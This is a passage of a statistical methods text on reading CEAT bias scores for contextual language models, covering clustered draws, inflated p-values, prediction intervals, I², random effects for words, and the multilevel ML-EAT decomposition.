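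Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and r is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in language models' judgements, applies the formula to 8,387 bias scores from 63 test items, or about 133 scores per item. The correlation between scores from the same item is only 0.066, but it reduces the effective number of scores to about 870.

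CEAT is a more extreme case because all its draws belong to one cluster. Suppose the study were repeated many times with new comments, and 5% of the variance in d came from which collection of comments the researcher used (r = 0.05). Then 10,000 draws would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and 1,000 draws to 19.6, so the other 9,000 add almost nothing.

The value of 0.05 is invented, but BERT's career and family scores differ greatly between random and shared sentences, which suggests that the shared part can be substantial.

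If a researcher computes a CES for each of k separate collections of comments, the standard error of the average CES is the standard deviation of the k scores divided by √k. This standard error accounts for differences between collections, but not for the error from using only a few names, which stays the same in every run.

### How many draws are enough

Guo and Caliskan repeated their 14 main tests on all four models with 1,000 draws instead of 10,000. The largest change in any CES was 0.06, in GPT-2, and the average change was 0.014. Changing the sentences moved BERT's scores far more than reducing the number of draws did.

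The formulas predict such small changes. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.025 with 1,000 draws and 0.008 with 10,000. A researcher who wants the CES to one decimal place gains very little from the extra 9,000 draws.

Five of the 56 results lost statistical significance with fewer draws, because p-values depend heavily on N. Guo and Caliskan's text lists I3 and I4 in GPT-2 among the five, but their table shows p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for both. The two intersectional tests that lost significance were I1 and I2, the tests for Black women, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.26. All five scores were close to zero, so the conclusions about the size of the bias stay the same.

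For results near a threshold, Guo and Caliskan suggest adding 500 draws at a time. This makes the CES more precise, but a researcher who stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will find too many significant results. Fixing N in advance is safer.

### What a run costs

Husse and Spitz timed CEAT on a single processor, averaging over ten runs. The times below are in seconds and don't include computing the vectors.

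| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 445 | 452 | 474 | 458 | 489 |
| Men's / women's names, career / family | 90 | 142 | 125 | 116 | 115 |

SEAT, which computes one score instead of thousands, took less than seven seconds on either test. Husse and Spitz say that the time grows roughly with the square of the number of words, but in their figures it grows more slowly. The flower test, with 25 words in each set instead of eight, needs almost ten times as many cosines but took only three to five times as long.

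Computing the vectors takes additional time. With 10,000 comments for each word, the model must process 320,000 comments for the career and family test and a million for the flower test. Storing a million BERT vectors takes about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A researcher can reuse the vectors for words that appear in more than one test, such as the pleasant and unpleasant words in the race tests.

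Using 1,000 comments per word would cut this work by nine-tenths. Husse and Spitz used that many when they ran SEAT on Reddit comments, and got scores of similar size with only 100 per word. A researcher could therefore run 1,000 draws on each of ten separate collections with the same amount of work as one standard CEAT.

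## Reading the spread: what the mean and its p-value leave out

CEAT produces thousands of effect sizes, but papers often report only their weighted mean, the CES, and its p-value. Two models can have the same CES and p-value even if one model's effect sizes are similar in every draw and the other's range from a strong stereotype to its opposite.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate the problem with two sets of medical studies that have the same mean and standard error. The first set is eight real trials of albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results differed by no more than chance would explain. The second is 80 invented studies whose results vary widely in both size and direction. Having more studies would normally make the mean more certain, but the invented results are scattered just enough to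 offset this. A doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two sets.

Later work with CEAT has the same gap. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) recommends the method because it considers a distribution of effect sizes, yet reports only a single score for each test, such as 0.6465 for flowers and insects. *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) also pools the scores into a CES and interprets its size with the usual thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

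### Results on the four intersectional tests

The table gives the CES from 10,000 draws for Guo and Caliskan's tests I1 to I4, which compare white men's names with the names of Black or Mexican American women. In each cell, the first score uses random sentences and the second uses the same sentences for all models. A positive score means the women's names lie closer to the women's stereotypes, relative to the white men's stereotypes, than the white men's names do.

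| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1, Black women | 1.24 / 1.25 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.02 / −0.19 |
| I2, Black women, emergent | 1.25 / 1.27 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.09 / 0.23 | 0.02 / −0.14 |
| I3, Mexican American women | 1.31 / 1.29 | 0.68 / 0.51 | −0.06 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.32 |
| I4, Mexican American women, emergent | 1.51 / 1.43 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.20 | −0.32 / −0.25 |

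In these results from 2021, ELMo has a large score on every test, and BERT has a medium or large one. GPT and GPT-2 have small scores, some positive and some negative.

Guo and Caliskan count 13 random-sentence results as stereotyped, but four of them are below the usual threshold for a small effect: GPT-2's two scores of 0.02 and GPT's scores of 0.07 and 0.16. GPT-2's score of −0.32 on I4 is larger in size than any of these four, but in the opposite direction. GPT-2 scores 0.38 on I3, even though I3 includes 11 of the 12 attribute words in I4.

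For I4, the paper also includes histograms of all 10,000 effect sizes in ELMo and GPT-2. Each bar's height shows the share of draws in a narrow bin of the range from −2 to 2, and its colour shows the average p-value from those draws' WEAT permutation tests. The vertical axis goes up to 0.36 for ELMo but only to 0.12 for GPT-2, because ELMo's scores are concentrated in a few bins near the upper limit of 2, while GPT-2's are spread over many more. The other histograms are only in Guo and Caliskan's online repository.

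### Why nearly every p-value is below 10⁻³⁰

Of the 112 p-values in Guo and Caliskan's main results, 100 are below 10⁻³⁰. They are this small mostly because of the large number of draws, so they are not overwhelming evidence of bias.

The standard error of the CES shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of draws the researcher chooses to make. With 100 times as many draws, the standard error is a tenth as large, even if the effect sizes vary just as much.

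The three draws of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7 from the pooling example had a mean of 0.2, a standard error of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.72. Repeating each value 3,333 times gives 9,999 draws with the same mean, and a third of them still have the opposite sign, but the standard error falls to 0.008 and the p-value to below 10⁻¹⁴⁴.

The next table shows the same effect for an invented test with a CES of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.9, assuming the effect sizes are normally distributed.

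| Draws | Standard error | p-value | Draws below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.48 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 49% |

GPT's results on I1 show this. With 1,000 draws, the CES is 0.05 and the p-value is just under 10⁻³. With 10,000 draws, the CES is 0.07 and the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰. Both CES values are negligible by the usual thresholds.

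A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ corresponds to a CES about 11.5 standard errors from zero. With 10,000 draws, that is only 0.115 standard deviations of the effect sizes. If the effect sizes are normally distributed, about 45% of draws have the opposite sign to the mean. A p-value below 10⁻³⁰ is therefore strong evidence that the mean over this collection of comments is not zero, but it doesn't show that the model's associations match the stereotype in well over half of contexts.

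CEAT's overall p-value tests only the hypothesis that the mean effect is zero. Higgins and colleagues distinguish this from the hypotheses that every effect is zero and that all effects point the same way. A model with strong biases in opposite directions could have a p-value near 1 because they cancel in the mean.

### Describing the spread

A researcher who has stored the effect sizes can describe their spread in several ways. The table shows the main ones, applied to the 9,999 repeated scores.

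| Summary | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share below zero | Count the negative effect sizes and divide by N | 33% |
| 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles | Sort the effect sizes and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% | −0.7 and 1.2 |
| Between-draw standard deviation | Take the square root of the between-draw variance | 0.77 |
| 95% prediction interval | See the formula below | −1.3 to 1.7 |
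| I² | Divide the between-draw variance by the sum of the between-draw and within-draw variances | 98% |

The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect size of a new draw should fall 95% of the time. The usual formula is:

CES ± t × √(between-draw variance + SE²)

Here, t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from few studies. Higgins and colleagues use N − 2 degrees of freedom, while *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) follows a more recent recommendation of N − 1. With thousands of draws, t is 1.96 either way and SE² is negligible, so the interval is the CES plus or minus about two between-draw standard deviations. A confidence interval for the mean would be only 0.18 to 0.22 in this example, and it shrinks as N grows, while the prediction interval approaches a fixed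 width.

In medicine, prediction intervals often change the conclusion of a meta-analysis. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, examined 479 meta-analyses that had a significant mean effect and some variation between studies. The prediction interval included zero in 72.4% of them, and in 20.3% of the 479 it included an effect as large as the mean but in the opposite direction.

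One of their examples pools seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, the steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. The prediction interval runs from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and the estimated chance that steroids would have no benefit or cause harm in a new setting is 14.7%.

The formula assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. In the repeated example, the prediction interval runs from −1.3 to 1.7, although every draw is between −0.7 and 1.2. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 40% of draws below zero, but the actual share is 33%. For a model such as ELMo, whose mean of 1.51 on I4 is close to the maximum of 2, the interval could include impossible scores.

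Chebyshev's inequality, which Higgins and colleagues mention, guarantees that at least 95% of effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, without assuming normality. They call the resulting intervals impractically wide, and in CEAT a standard deviation of 0.9 would give an interval wider than the full range from −2 to 2.

The percentiles are a better choice in CEAT because it has thousands of draws, and each effect size is calculated exactly from the vectors in its draw. A medical meta-analysis usually has too few studies for useful percentiles, and Higgins and colleagues warn that a histogram of study results exaggerates the real variation because each result includes sampling error. In CEAT, the standard error of a share such as 33% is at most half a percentage point with 10,000 draws and 1.6 points with 1,000. Like the standard error of the CES, these figures apply only to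 the collection of comments that the researcher sampled.

Siemens and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of effects beyond a threshold that matters in practice. In a meta-analysis of exercise programmes for heart failure, they estimate that the programmes would produce a meaningful improvement in quality of life in 65.2% of comparable studies and meaningful harm in 2.6%. A CEAT report could give the shares of draws above 0.2, below −0.2 and in between. It could also give the share of draws that are significant in their own permutation tests, since CEAT already stores those p-values.

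### Clusters and tails

Even the mean and standard deviation do not determine the shape of the distribution. The three invented distributions below all have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so they have the same standard error, p-value and prediction interval.

| Distribution of effect sizes | Draws below zero |
|---|---|
| One symmetrical hump (normal distribution) | 40% |
| Two equal clusters, at −0.58 and 0.98 | 50% |
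| A fifth of draws at −1.36, the rest at 0.59 | 20% |

In the second distribution, no draw is near the mean. This could happen if an influential word has two common uses. "Frank", one of the white men's names in I1, is also an adjective, and "cook", one of the attribute words in I3 and I4, is both a noun and a verb. The third distribution has a long tail on one side. Most draws show a moderate stereotype, while a minority show a strong association in the opposite direction.

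A histogram makes both a long tail and a gap between two clusters easy to see. Percentiles show the tail but can miss the gap. Higgins and colleagues discuss mixture models, which treat the effects as coming from several unknown groups, but a researcher with a histogram can often more simply read the sentences for some draws from each cluster to see what distinguishes them.

### I² and its limits

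Many meta-analyses report I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. In terms of CEAT's formulas:

I² = between-draw variance / (between-draw variance + within-draw variance)

When the within-draw variance V differs between draws, researchers usually calculate I² as (Q − (N − 1))/Q, or as zero if this is negative. For the three draws of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, Q is 182, so I² is 180/182, or 99%.

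I² is a ratio, so it doesn't show how far apart the effects are. Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, in *Basics of meta-analysis*, give the example of a treatment with a mean effect of 50 points. A reader would want to know whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90, but can't tell from I².

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (*Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, 2008) showed this in a simulation based on 70 trials of a treatment for heart attacks. They kept the underlying variation between trials the same but made each trial more precise, as if it had more patients. With 64 times the precision, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimated variance between trials rose only from 0.018 to 0.028.

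CEAT makes the problem worse because its within-draw variance isn't a sampling variance. Suppose three draws give scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with a V of 0.01. I² is then 89%. If every association in the model were about a third as large, the scores would stay the same but V would fall to 0.001, raising I² to 99%. That matches the I² for the draws of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, which differ even in the direction of the bias.

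Replacing CEAT's V with the usual approximation for the variance of Cohen's d changes I² to about 69% for the widely scattered draws and to zero for the three that agree more closely. Setting V to zero makes I² 100% whenever the draws differ at all. The between-draw standard deviation is more useful because it is in the same units as d.

### Recovering GPT-2's spread from its p-value

Guo and Caliskan report that GPT-2's scores vary the most, followed by those of GPT, BERT and ELMo, but their tables give no standard deviations. A reader can sometimes recover one from the CES, the p-value and the number of draws. If z is the number of standard errors between the CES and zero, then:

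standard deviation = √N × |CES| / z

On I1 with 1,000 draws, GPT-2 has a CES of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.06. A two-sided p-value of 0.06 corresponds to a z of 1.88, so the standard error is 0.05/1.88, or 0.027. Multiplying the standard error by √1,000 (31.6) gives a standard deviation of 0.84.

Rounding makes this figure uncertain. For their main results, Guo and Caliskan say they rounded the CES down and the p-value up. If they did the same here, the CES and the p-value are both between 0.05 and 0.06, so the standard deviation is between 0.81 and 1.01. With ordinary rounding, it would be between 0.74 and 0.94.

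The formula also gives the share of draws on each side of zero. The CES divided by the standard deviation equals z/√N, so under a normal distribution the share of draws with the same sign as the mean is Φ(z/√N). Calculating this share requires only the p-value and the number of draws. The table shows both calculations for the four positive scores on I1 to I4 that have informative p-values with 1,000 draws. Where the paper gives only an upper limit, such as 10⁻³, the calculation assumes that the exact p-value lies between that limit and the next lower power of ten.

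| Test | CES | Reported p-value | Standard deviation | Draws below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1, GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.81 to 1.01 | 48% |
| I2, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.82 to 1.12 | 49% |
| I1, GPT | 0.05 | < 10⁻³ | 0.41 to 0.58 | 45% to 46% |
| I4, GPT | 0.14 | < 10⁻²⁷ | 0.40 to 0.43 | 36% |

GPT-2's scores on the tests for Black women vary about twice as much as GPT's and are almost as likely to be negative as positive. With a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.9, a normal distribution would put about 43% of draws above 0.2 and 39% below −0.2. About 20% would be above 0.8, a large bias in the stereotyped direction, and 17% would be below −0.8. Reporting the result as a significant stereotype of 0.02, as in the run with 10,000 draws, leaves out nearly all of this variation.

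The sign shares depend on the normality assumption. A distribution with 18% of draws at 2.00 and 82% at −0.37 would also have a mean of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. The published CES and p-value can't rule out such a shape, but a histogram could.

The effect size d would vary between draws even if the sentences had no systematic effect. If each name's association were random in every draw and unrelated to its group, the standard deviation of d would be 2/√(n − 1), where n is the total number of names, or 0.42 for the 24 names in these tests. GPT's spread on I4 is about this size, but GPT-2's is roughly twice as large, so independent random variation in the names' associations cannot explain GPT-2's spread. One possible cause is that all the names in a draw share the same attribute vectors. If the two groups' names lie in different parts of the vector space, a change in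 the attribute vectors could move all of one group's associations together and reverse the sign of d.

### When the mean is still useful

The mean is the natural summary when a researcher cares about the total effect over many sentences. Higgins and colleagues note that a health service may care most about a treatment's average benefit, even if it varies between settings. A developer comparing two versions of a model on the same sentences also needs a single number to tell whether the association has weakened overall.

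A large mean also limits how often the sign can reverse. Because d cannot exceed 2, the share of positive draws must be at least half the CES. ELMo's CES on I4 is 1.51, so at least 75% of its draws are positive, whether or not they are normally distributed. The real share is probably much higher. ELMo's published CES and p-value on the test of young and old people's names imply a standard deviation of about 0.4. A similar spread around 1.51 would put almost no draws below zero, so the mean is a good summary of the direction of ELMo's bias.

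For a CES of 0.02, the same bound guarantees only that at least 1% of draws are positive. A model can have a mean near zero because it has little bias in any context or because large biases cancel out, so the choice of summary can change how models rank. Guo and Caliskan call GPT-2 the least biased of the four models because its mean scores are generally the smallest. On I1, its CES with random sentences is 0.02, compared with 0.07 for GPT. But if the effect sizes are normally distributed, the recovered standard deviations imply that the average absolute effect size is about 0.7 in GPT-2 and 0.4 in GPT.

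Ranking models by this average size could mislead too, because random variation alone increases it. GPT-2's wide spread could reflect real associations or noise, depending on whether cosine similarity is meaningful in its vectors. Reporting the CES with the between-draw standard deviation and the share of draws on each side of zero would at least distinguish a model with consistently small scores from one whose large scores cancel out.

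## What each effect size already averages away

Even a histogram of all 10,000 effect sizes leaves out some of the variation in a model's associations. Each d averages over dozens of unrelated sentences, uses the same few names as every other d, and reduces two groups' associations to a single difference.

### No draw shows the bias in one context

In test I1, which compares white men's names with Black women's, each draw uses 24 names and 26 attribute words, so one effect size depends on 50 unrelated Reddit comments. A d of 1.2 from one draw therefore doesn't show that the model has a bias of 1.2 in any particular context.

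This matters if the bias depends on the kind of sentence. Guo and Caliskan give a small example from BERT, which filled the blank after "Men excel in" with "science" and the blank after "Women excel in" with "sports". In sentences about what a man or woman is known for, it filled in "wit" for both. They also suggest that some negative CEAT scores arise because certain words occur more often in contexts that contradict the stereotype, but they did not sort the comments to check.

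An invented example shows how much this mixing can hide. Suppose a test compares how strongly 12 men's names and 12 women's names are associated with career and family. In comments about work, the men's names are more associated with career and the women's with family. In comments about social life, the pattern reverses. Within each group and kind of comment, the associations have a standard deviation of 0.04.

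| Comments used | Mean association, men's names | Mean association, women's names | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about work | 0.06 | −0.06 | about 1.7 |
| 80% about work | 0.036 | −0.036 | about 1.0 |
| Half about work | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| All about social life | −0.06 | 0.06 | about −1.7 |

With an even mixture, CEAT's histogram would be a single hump centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Random associations unrelated to gender would give the same mean and standard deviation. More draws wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since the chance that all 24 names come from the same kind of comment is about 1 in 8 million. The 80% row also shows that the score can rise from 0 to 1.0 with the same model because the corpus has more comments about work.

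### Sorting the sentences by kind

Guo and Caliskan report no breakdown by kind of sentence, but a researcher could produce one from the vectors that CEAT already uses:

1. Before computing any effect sizes, label each name's comments by topic, tone or the name's grammatical role. On Reddit, the forum in which a comment appeared is a rough guide to its topic.
2. In each draw, take all the names' vectors from comments with the same label.
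3. Use the same attribute vectors for every label, so that any differences come from the names' comments.
4. Compare the labels using the raw gap between the groups' mean associations as well as d, because the scatter among names may also differ between labels.

Sorting also removes the effect of groups appearing in different kinds of comments at different rates. Suppose every name's association with career is 0.10 higher in comments about work. If 80% of the comments with men's names are about work but 30% of those with women's names are, the overall gap is 0.05, even though there is no gap within either kind of comment.

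Rare names limit how finely a researcher can sort comments. A name with 50 comments averages only ten per topic across five topics, and some topics may have none. The researcher should also choose the labels in advance. Testing 20 labels at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about one significant result by chance, even if the bias were zero in all of them.

A researcher can avoid splitting the data by using regression, for example to predict each draw's d from the share of its names' comments that are about work. In the invented example with an even mixture, this share would explain about two-thirds of the variance in d, although the histogram looks like random noise. But few draws would have a share below 30% or above 70%, so the researcher would have to extrapolate to estimate the bias when all the comments are about work.

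It is more direct to use the association of each name in each comment:

association = baseline + a × group + b × work + c × (group × work) + error

Here, "group" is 1 for men's names and 0 for women's, and "work" is 1 for comments about work and 0 for other comments. The coefficient a is the gap in other comments, and c is how much the gap changes in comments about work. In the invented example, a is −0.12 and c is 0.24, so the gap in comments about work is 0.12. The equation can also include tone and grammatical role, which helps when these features occur together.

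### The same names in every draw

Every draw of I1 uses the same twelve names, including Aisha and Keisha, to represent Black women, so more draws don't show how the score would change with twelve different names.

The usual approximation for the standard error of d gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. For BERT's random-sentence score of 0.77 on I1, with 12 names in each group, it is:

√(24/144 + 0.77²/48) = 0.42

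This gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 1.60. The number of draws does not appear in the formula, so more draws would not narrow the interval.

The figure of 0.42 is approximate. It doesn't account for the upper limit on d, and it includes scatter from the names' comments, which averages out over many draws. Both of these inflate it. It also leaves out the effect of the choice of attribute words, which lowers it.

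Resampling the names gives a better estimate of how much the mean d depends on them. The researcher picks 12 names from each group's list at random, allowing repeats, recomputes the mean d over all the draws, and repeats this several hundred times. This requires calculating no new cosines if the researcher has stored each name's association in every draw. Leaving out one name at a time shows whether a single name, such as the ambiguous "Frank", accounts for much of the score.

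Guo and Caliskan's three race tests show that word lists can matter a lot. All three compare white and Black people's names on pleasantness, and the table gives each test's CES with random sentences.

| Names per group | Attribute words per set | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 16 (same names as above) | 8 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.21 |

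Changing the names lowers ELMo's score from 0.49 to 0.15, even though the two lists share several names, including Brad and Emily. BERT's score barely changes with the names but falls from 0.47 to 0.02 with the shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The p-values for both ELMo scores and for BERT's 0.47 are below 10⁻³⁰, so even an extremely small p-value does not guarantee that a similar word list would give a similar result.

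### Words as a sample

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades, and Herbert Clark named it in the title of a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Clark argued that the words in an experiment are a sample of the words the researcher could have used, which makes them a random effect. Researchers commit the fallacy when they treat their words as a fixed effect, as if those were the only words of interest, but draw conclusions about language in general.

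The warning applies to the psychological tests on which WEAT is based. Wolsiefer explains that an analysis of implicit attitudes that ignores variation between stimuli supports conclusions only about the stimuli used, so a significant result may not replicate with a different but comparable set. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) gives the example of tests that use pictures of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups, and says that researchers seldom account for how they sampled the pictures.

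Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed only for variation between participants, or only for variation between words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test that combined both sources of variation was too conservative when words or participants differed little.

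Raaijmakers and colleagues dispute that researchers must always treat words as random, according to Schuurman's (2011) slides on the debate. They argue that researchers rarely choose words at random, and that differences between words cause much less bias if researchers carefully match the words in each condition. For CEAT, this would mean matching names on frequency and on how the tokenizer splits them, which the standard lists don't do.

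Treating words as fixed can also be right for some questions. The attribute words in I1 are nearly the full list of stereotypes of Black women from Ghavami and Peplau's study. If the question is whether a model reproduces that list, the words are the whole population of interest. The twelve names are different, because few researchers are interested in particular names such as Aisha and Keisha for their own sake.

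### Models with several random effects

CEAT's random-effects formula treats only the sentences as a sample. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that traditional analyses of variance could handle just one random effect, usually the participants, while mixed models can include several. In its simplest form, a mixed model for CEAT describes the association of name i in comment j:

association = baseline + gap × group + nameᵢ + errorᵢⱼ

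The term nameᵢ is the amount by which a name differs from its group's average in all its comments. Its standard deviation, τ, measures variation between names, and the standard deviation of the error, σ, measures variation between comments with the same name. With n names per group and m comments per name, the standard error of the gap is:

√(2(τ² + σ²/m)/n)

More comments shrink only the second part. The table uses invented values of 0.05 for τ and 0.10 for σ.

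| Names per group | Comments per name | Standard error, names fixed | Standard error, names random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 0.0041 | 0.0208 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0204 |
| 48 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0104 |

When names are treated as random, using a hundred times as many comments hardly changes the standard error, but using four times as many names halves it. Suppose the gap is 0.03, with 12 names per group and 10,000 comments per name. The gap is more than 70 standard errors from zero if the names are treated as fixed, but only 1.5 if they are treated as random, which isn't significant.

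A fuller model would predict each cosine and treat the attribute words as random too. It would need random intercepts, which let a word have higher or lower cosines overall, and random slopes, which let an effect differ from word to word. If "Latisha" is far from all attribute words, its low intercept cancels out when the test subtracts the mean cosine for one attribute set from the mean for the other. If it is unusually far from "leader" words but not from the others, the difference remains, and only a random slope can account for it.

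The structure also depends on how the researcher chose the sentences. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* distinguishes crossed factors from nested ones. In CEAT, names and attribute words are crossed because the test compares every name with every attribute word. Comments are nested within names because each name has its own set of comments. Putting all the names into the same sentences would also cross names with sentences, so the model could separate the effect of a sentence from that of a name.

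### Bayesian estimates for each word

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) builds a model of this kind for static embeddings. The model predicts cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). For each target word, such as "muslim" or "priest", it estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes of that word's own group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral descriptions of people, and other neutral words.

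The model assumes that the target words' averages for each kind scatter around a shared mean:

distance to own stereotype, for each word ~ Normal(shared mean, σ)

The model's prior for each shared mean is centred near 1, the distance between unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Updating this prior with the observed distances gives a range of plausible values for each target word and for the shared mean. Estimates for words with little data move towards the shared mean, so a few unusual distances have less influence.

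In all three sets of embeddings that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak studied, religious words were not systematically closer to their own group's stereotypes than to those of other groups. The ranges were fairly wide, and individual words differed a lot. The word "muslim" lay closest to stereotypes of Muslims, while "priest" lay closest to neutral descriptions of people. Looking at each word also showed that a method for removing religious bias brought the shared means closer together but left "muslim" about as close to its stereotypes, relative to the other words, as before.

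Their criticism of WEAT is less convincing. They generated 256 random cosines for 16 target words with no bias and picked a case with a d of 1.27. They report that about 38% of 10,000 such simulations gave a score at least as extreme. But with 16 words and no bias, d has a standard deviation of 2/√15, or 0.52, so fewer than 1% of simulations should reach 1.27 in either direction. The permutation test also has the correct false positive rate here.

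Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak attribute the problem to averaging the cosines for each target word before testing. Averaging discards useful detail, but treating all 256 cosines as independent would be worse in real embeddings, because all the cosines for a target word depend on that word's vector. Their model has the advantage of keeping the individual cosines while recording which target word each belongs to.

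They note that CEAT uses a distribution over contexts but still standardises averaged differences and summarises them in one number. Extending their model to contextual embeddings would require another level, with comments grouped within names. It would also need random effects for attribute words, which their version lacks.

### One difference between two groups

A positive d doesn't show which stereotypes either group's names lean towards. BERT's 0.77 on I1 could mean that Black women's names lean towards stereotypes of Black women and white men's names towards stereotypes of white men. It could also mean that both groups' names lean towards stereotypes of white men, and white men's names lean further.

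Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, developed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test to tell such cases apart. It has three levels:

- Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
- Level 2 gives each group its own effect size. It averages each attribute word's cosines with the group's target words, subtracts the mean for B from the mean for A, and divides by the standard deviation over all the attribute words. A permutation test shuffles the attribute words between A and B.
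- Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the raw cosines for each of the four pairings of a group with an attribute set.

At Level 2, each group can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, which makes nine patterns for two groups. A lean counts only if it is significant and has an effect size of at least 0.2. The next table shows the results for the ten original tests on GloVe. A positive Level 2 score means that the group leans towards the first attribute, and an asterisk marks a significant score.

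| Groups | Attributes | Level 1 | Level 2, first group | Level 2, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| White / Black people's names (32 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| White / Black people's names (16 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant (25 words each) | 1.49 | 0.35 | −0.39 |
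| White / Black people's names (16 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant (8 words each) | 1.28 | 1.12* | 0.63 |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.38 | −0.65 | −1.20* |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* |

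All the Level 1 scores are large, but the two groups compared lean significantly in opposite directions only for flowers and insects and for instruments and weapons, not in any of the social tests. Young and old people's names both lean towards pleasant words, so the score of 1.21 doesn't show that old people's names are linked with unpleasantness. In the career and family test, the women's names lean strongly towards family, while the men's names have no significant lean.

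A group may lean toward one attribute set even if its score isn't significant. A permutation test with eight words in each attribute set needs a Level 2 score of roughly 0.8 to reach significance, and one with 25 words needs roughly 0.5. The white names' score of 0.46 falls just short of the lower threshold. In five of the eight social tests, the two groups' scores have opposite signs, and longer word lists might make some of those differences significant.

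Level 3 shows that the underlying differences can be small. Mathematics words have a mean cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, while arts words have means of 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of 0.01 are enough for a Level 1 score of 1.05. Black people's names have mean cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with both pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that these names were too rare in the training text, and that more representative text might reduce the bias better than aggressive filtering.

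The levels can also change how we interpret a trend. In embeddings that other researchers trained on books from each decade, the Level 1 score for mathematics, arts and gender fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, close to its value in the 1920s. But in the 1920s arts words leaned significantly towards female terms, while in the 1990s neither subject leaned significantly towards either gender.

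In CLIP, a model that compares images with text, a change of wording reversed the sign of the Level 1 score. Wolfe and colleagues compared pictures of white and Black people on pleasantness and got a score of 1.05 with single words, but −1.20 when they put "a picture that brings to mind" before each word. With either wording, the pictures of both groups leaned significantly towards unpleasant words, so the sign showed only which group's pictures leaned further.

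### Adding the group level to CEAT

Wolfe and colleagues say their levels do not yet suit CEAT because it uses thousands of sentences. But the levels would be easy to compute, since every draw already includes the necessary cosines. The mean association of each group's names is the numerator of that group's Level 2 formula, and the difference between the two means is the numerator of d. CEAT could store both means instead of only their difference.

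The three draws below are invented. They all have the same d, assuming a standard deviation of 0.04 within each group, but they show different patterns.

| Draw | Mean association, group X | Mean association, group Y | d | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.2 | Both towards A |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 1.2 | X towards A, Y towards B |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 1.2 | Both towards B |

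In a histogram, all three would fall in the same bar. A scatter plot with one point per draw and one group's mean on each axis would separate them.

Deciding whether a group really leans is harder. Each draw uses one sentence per word, so its cosines are noisy, and classifying draws separately would put many of them in "neither" even if the group had a consistent lean. It would be better to average each group's association over many draws first, then resample names and attribute words to estimate the uncertainty. Both groups must use the same resampled attribute words, because an unusual attribute word affects both.

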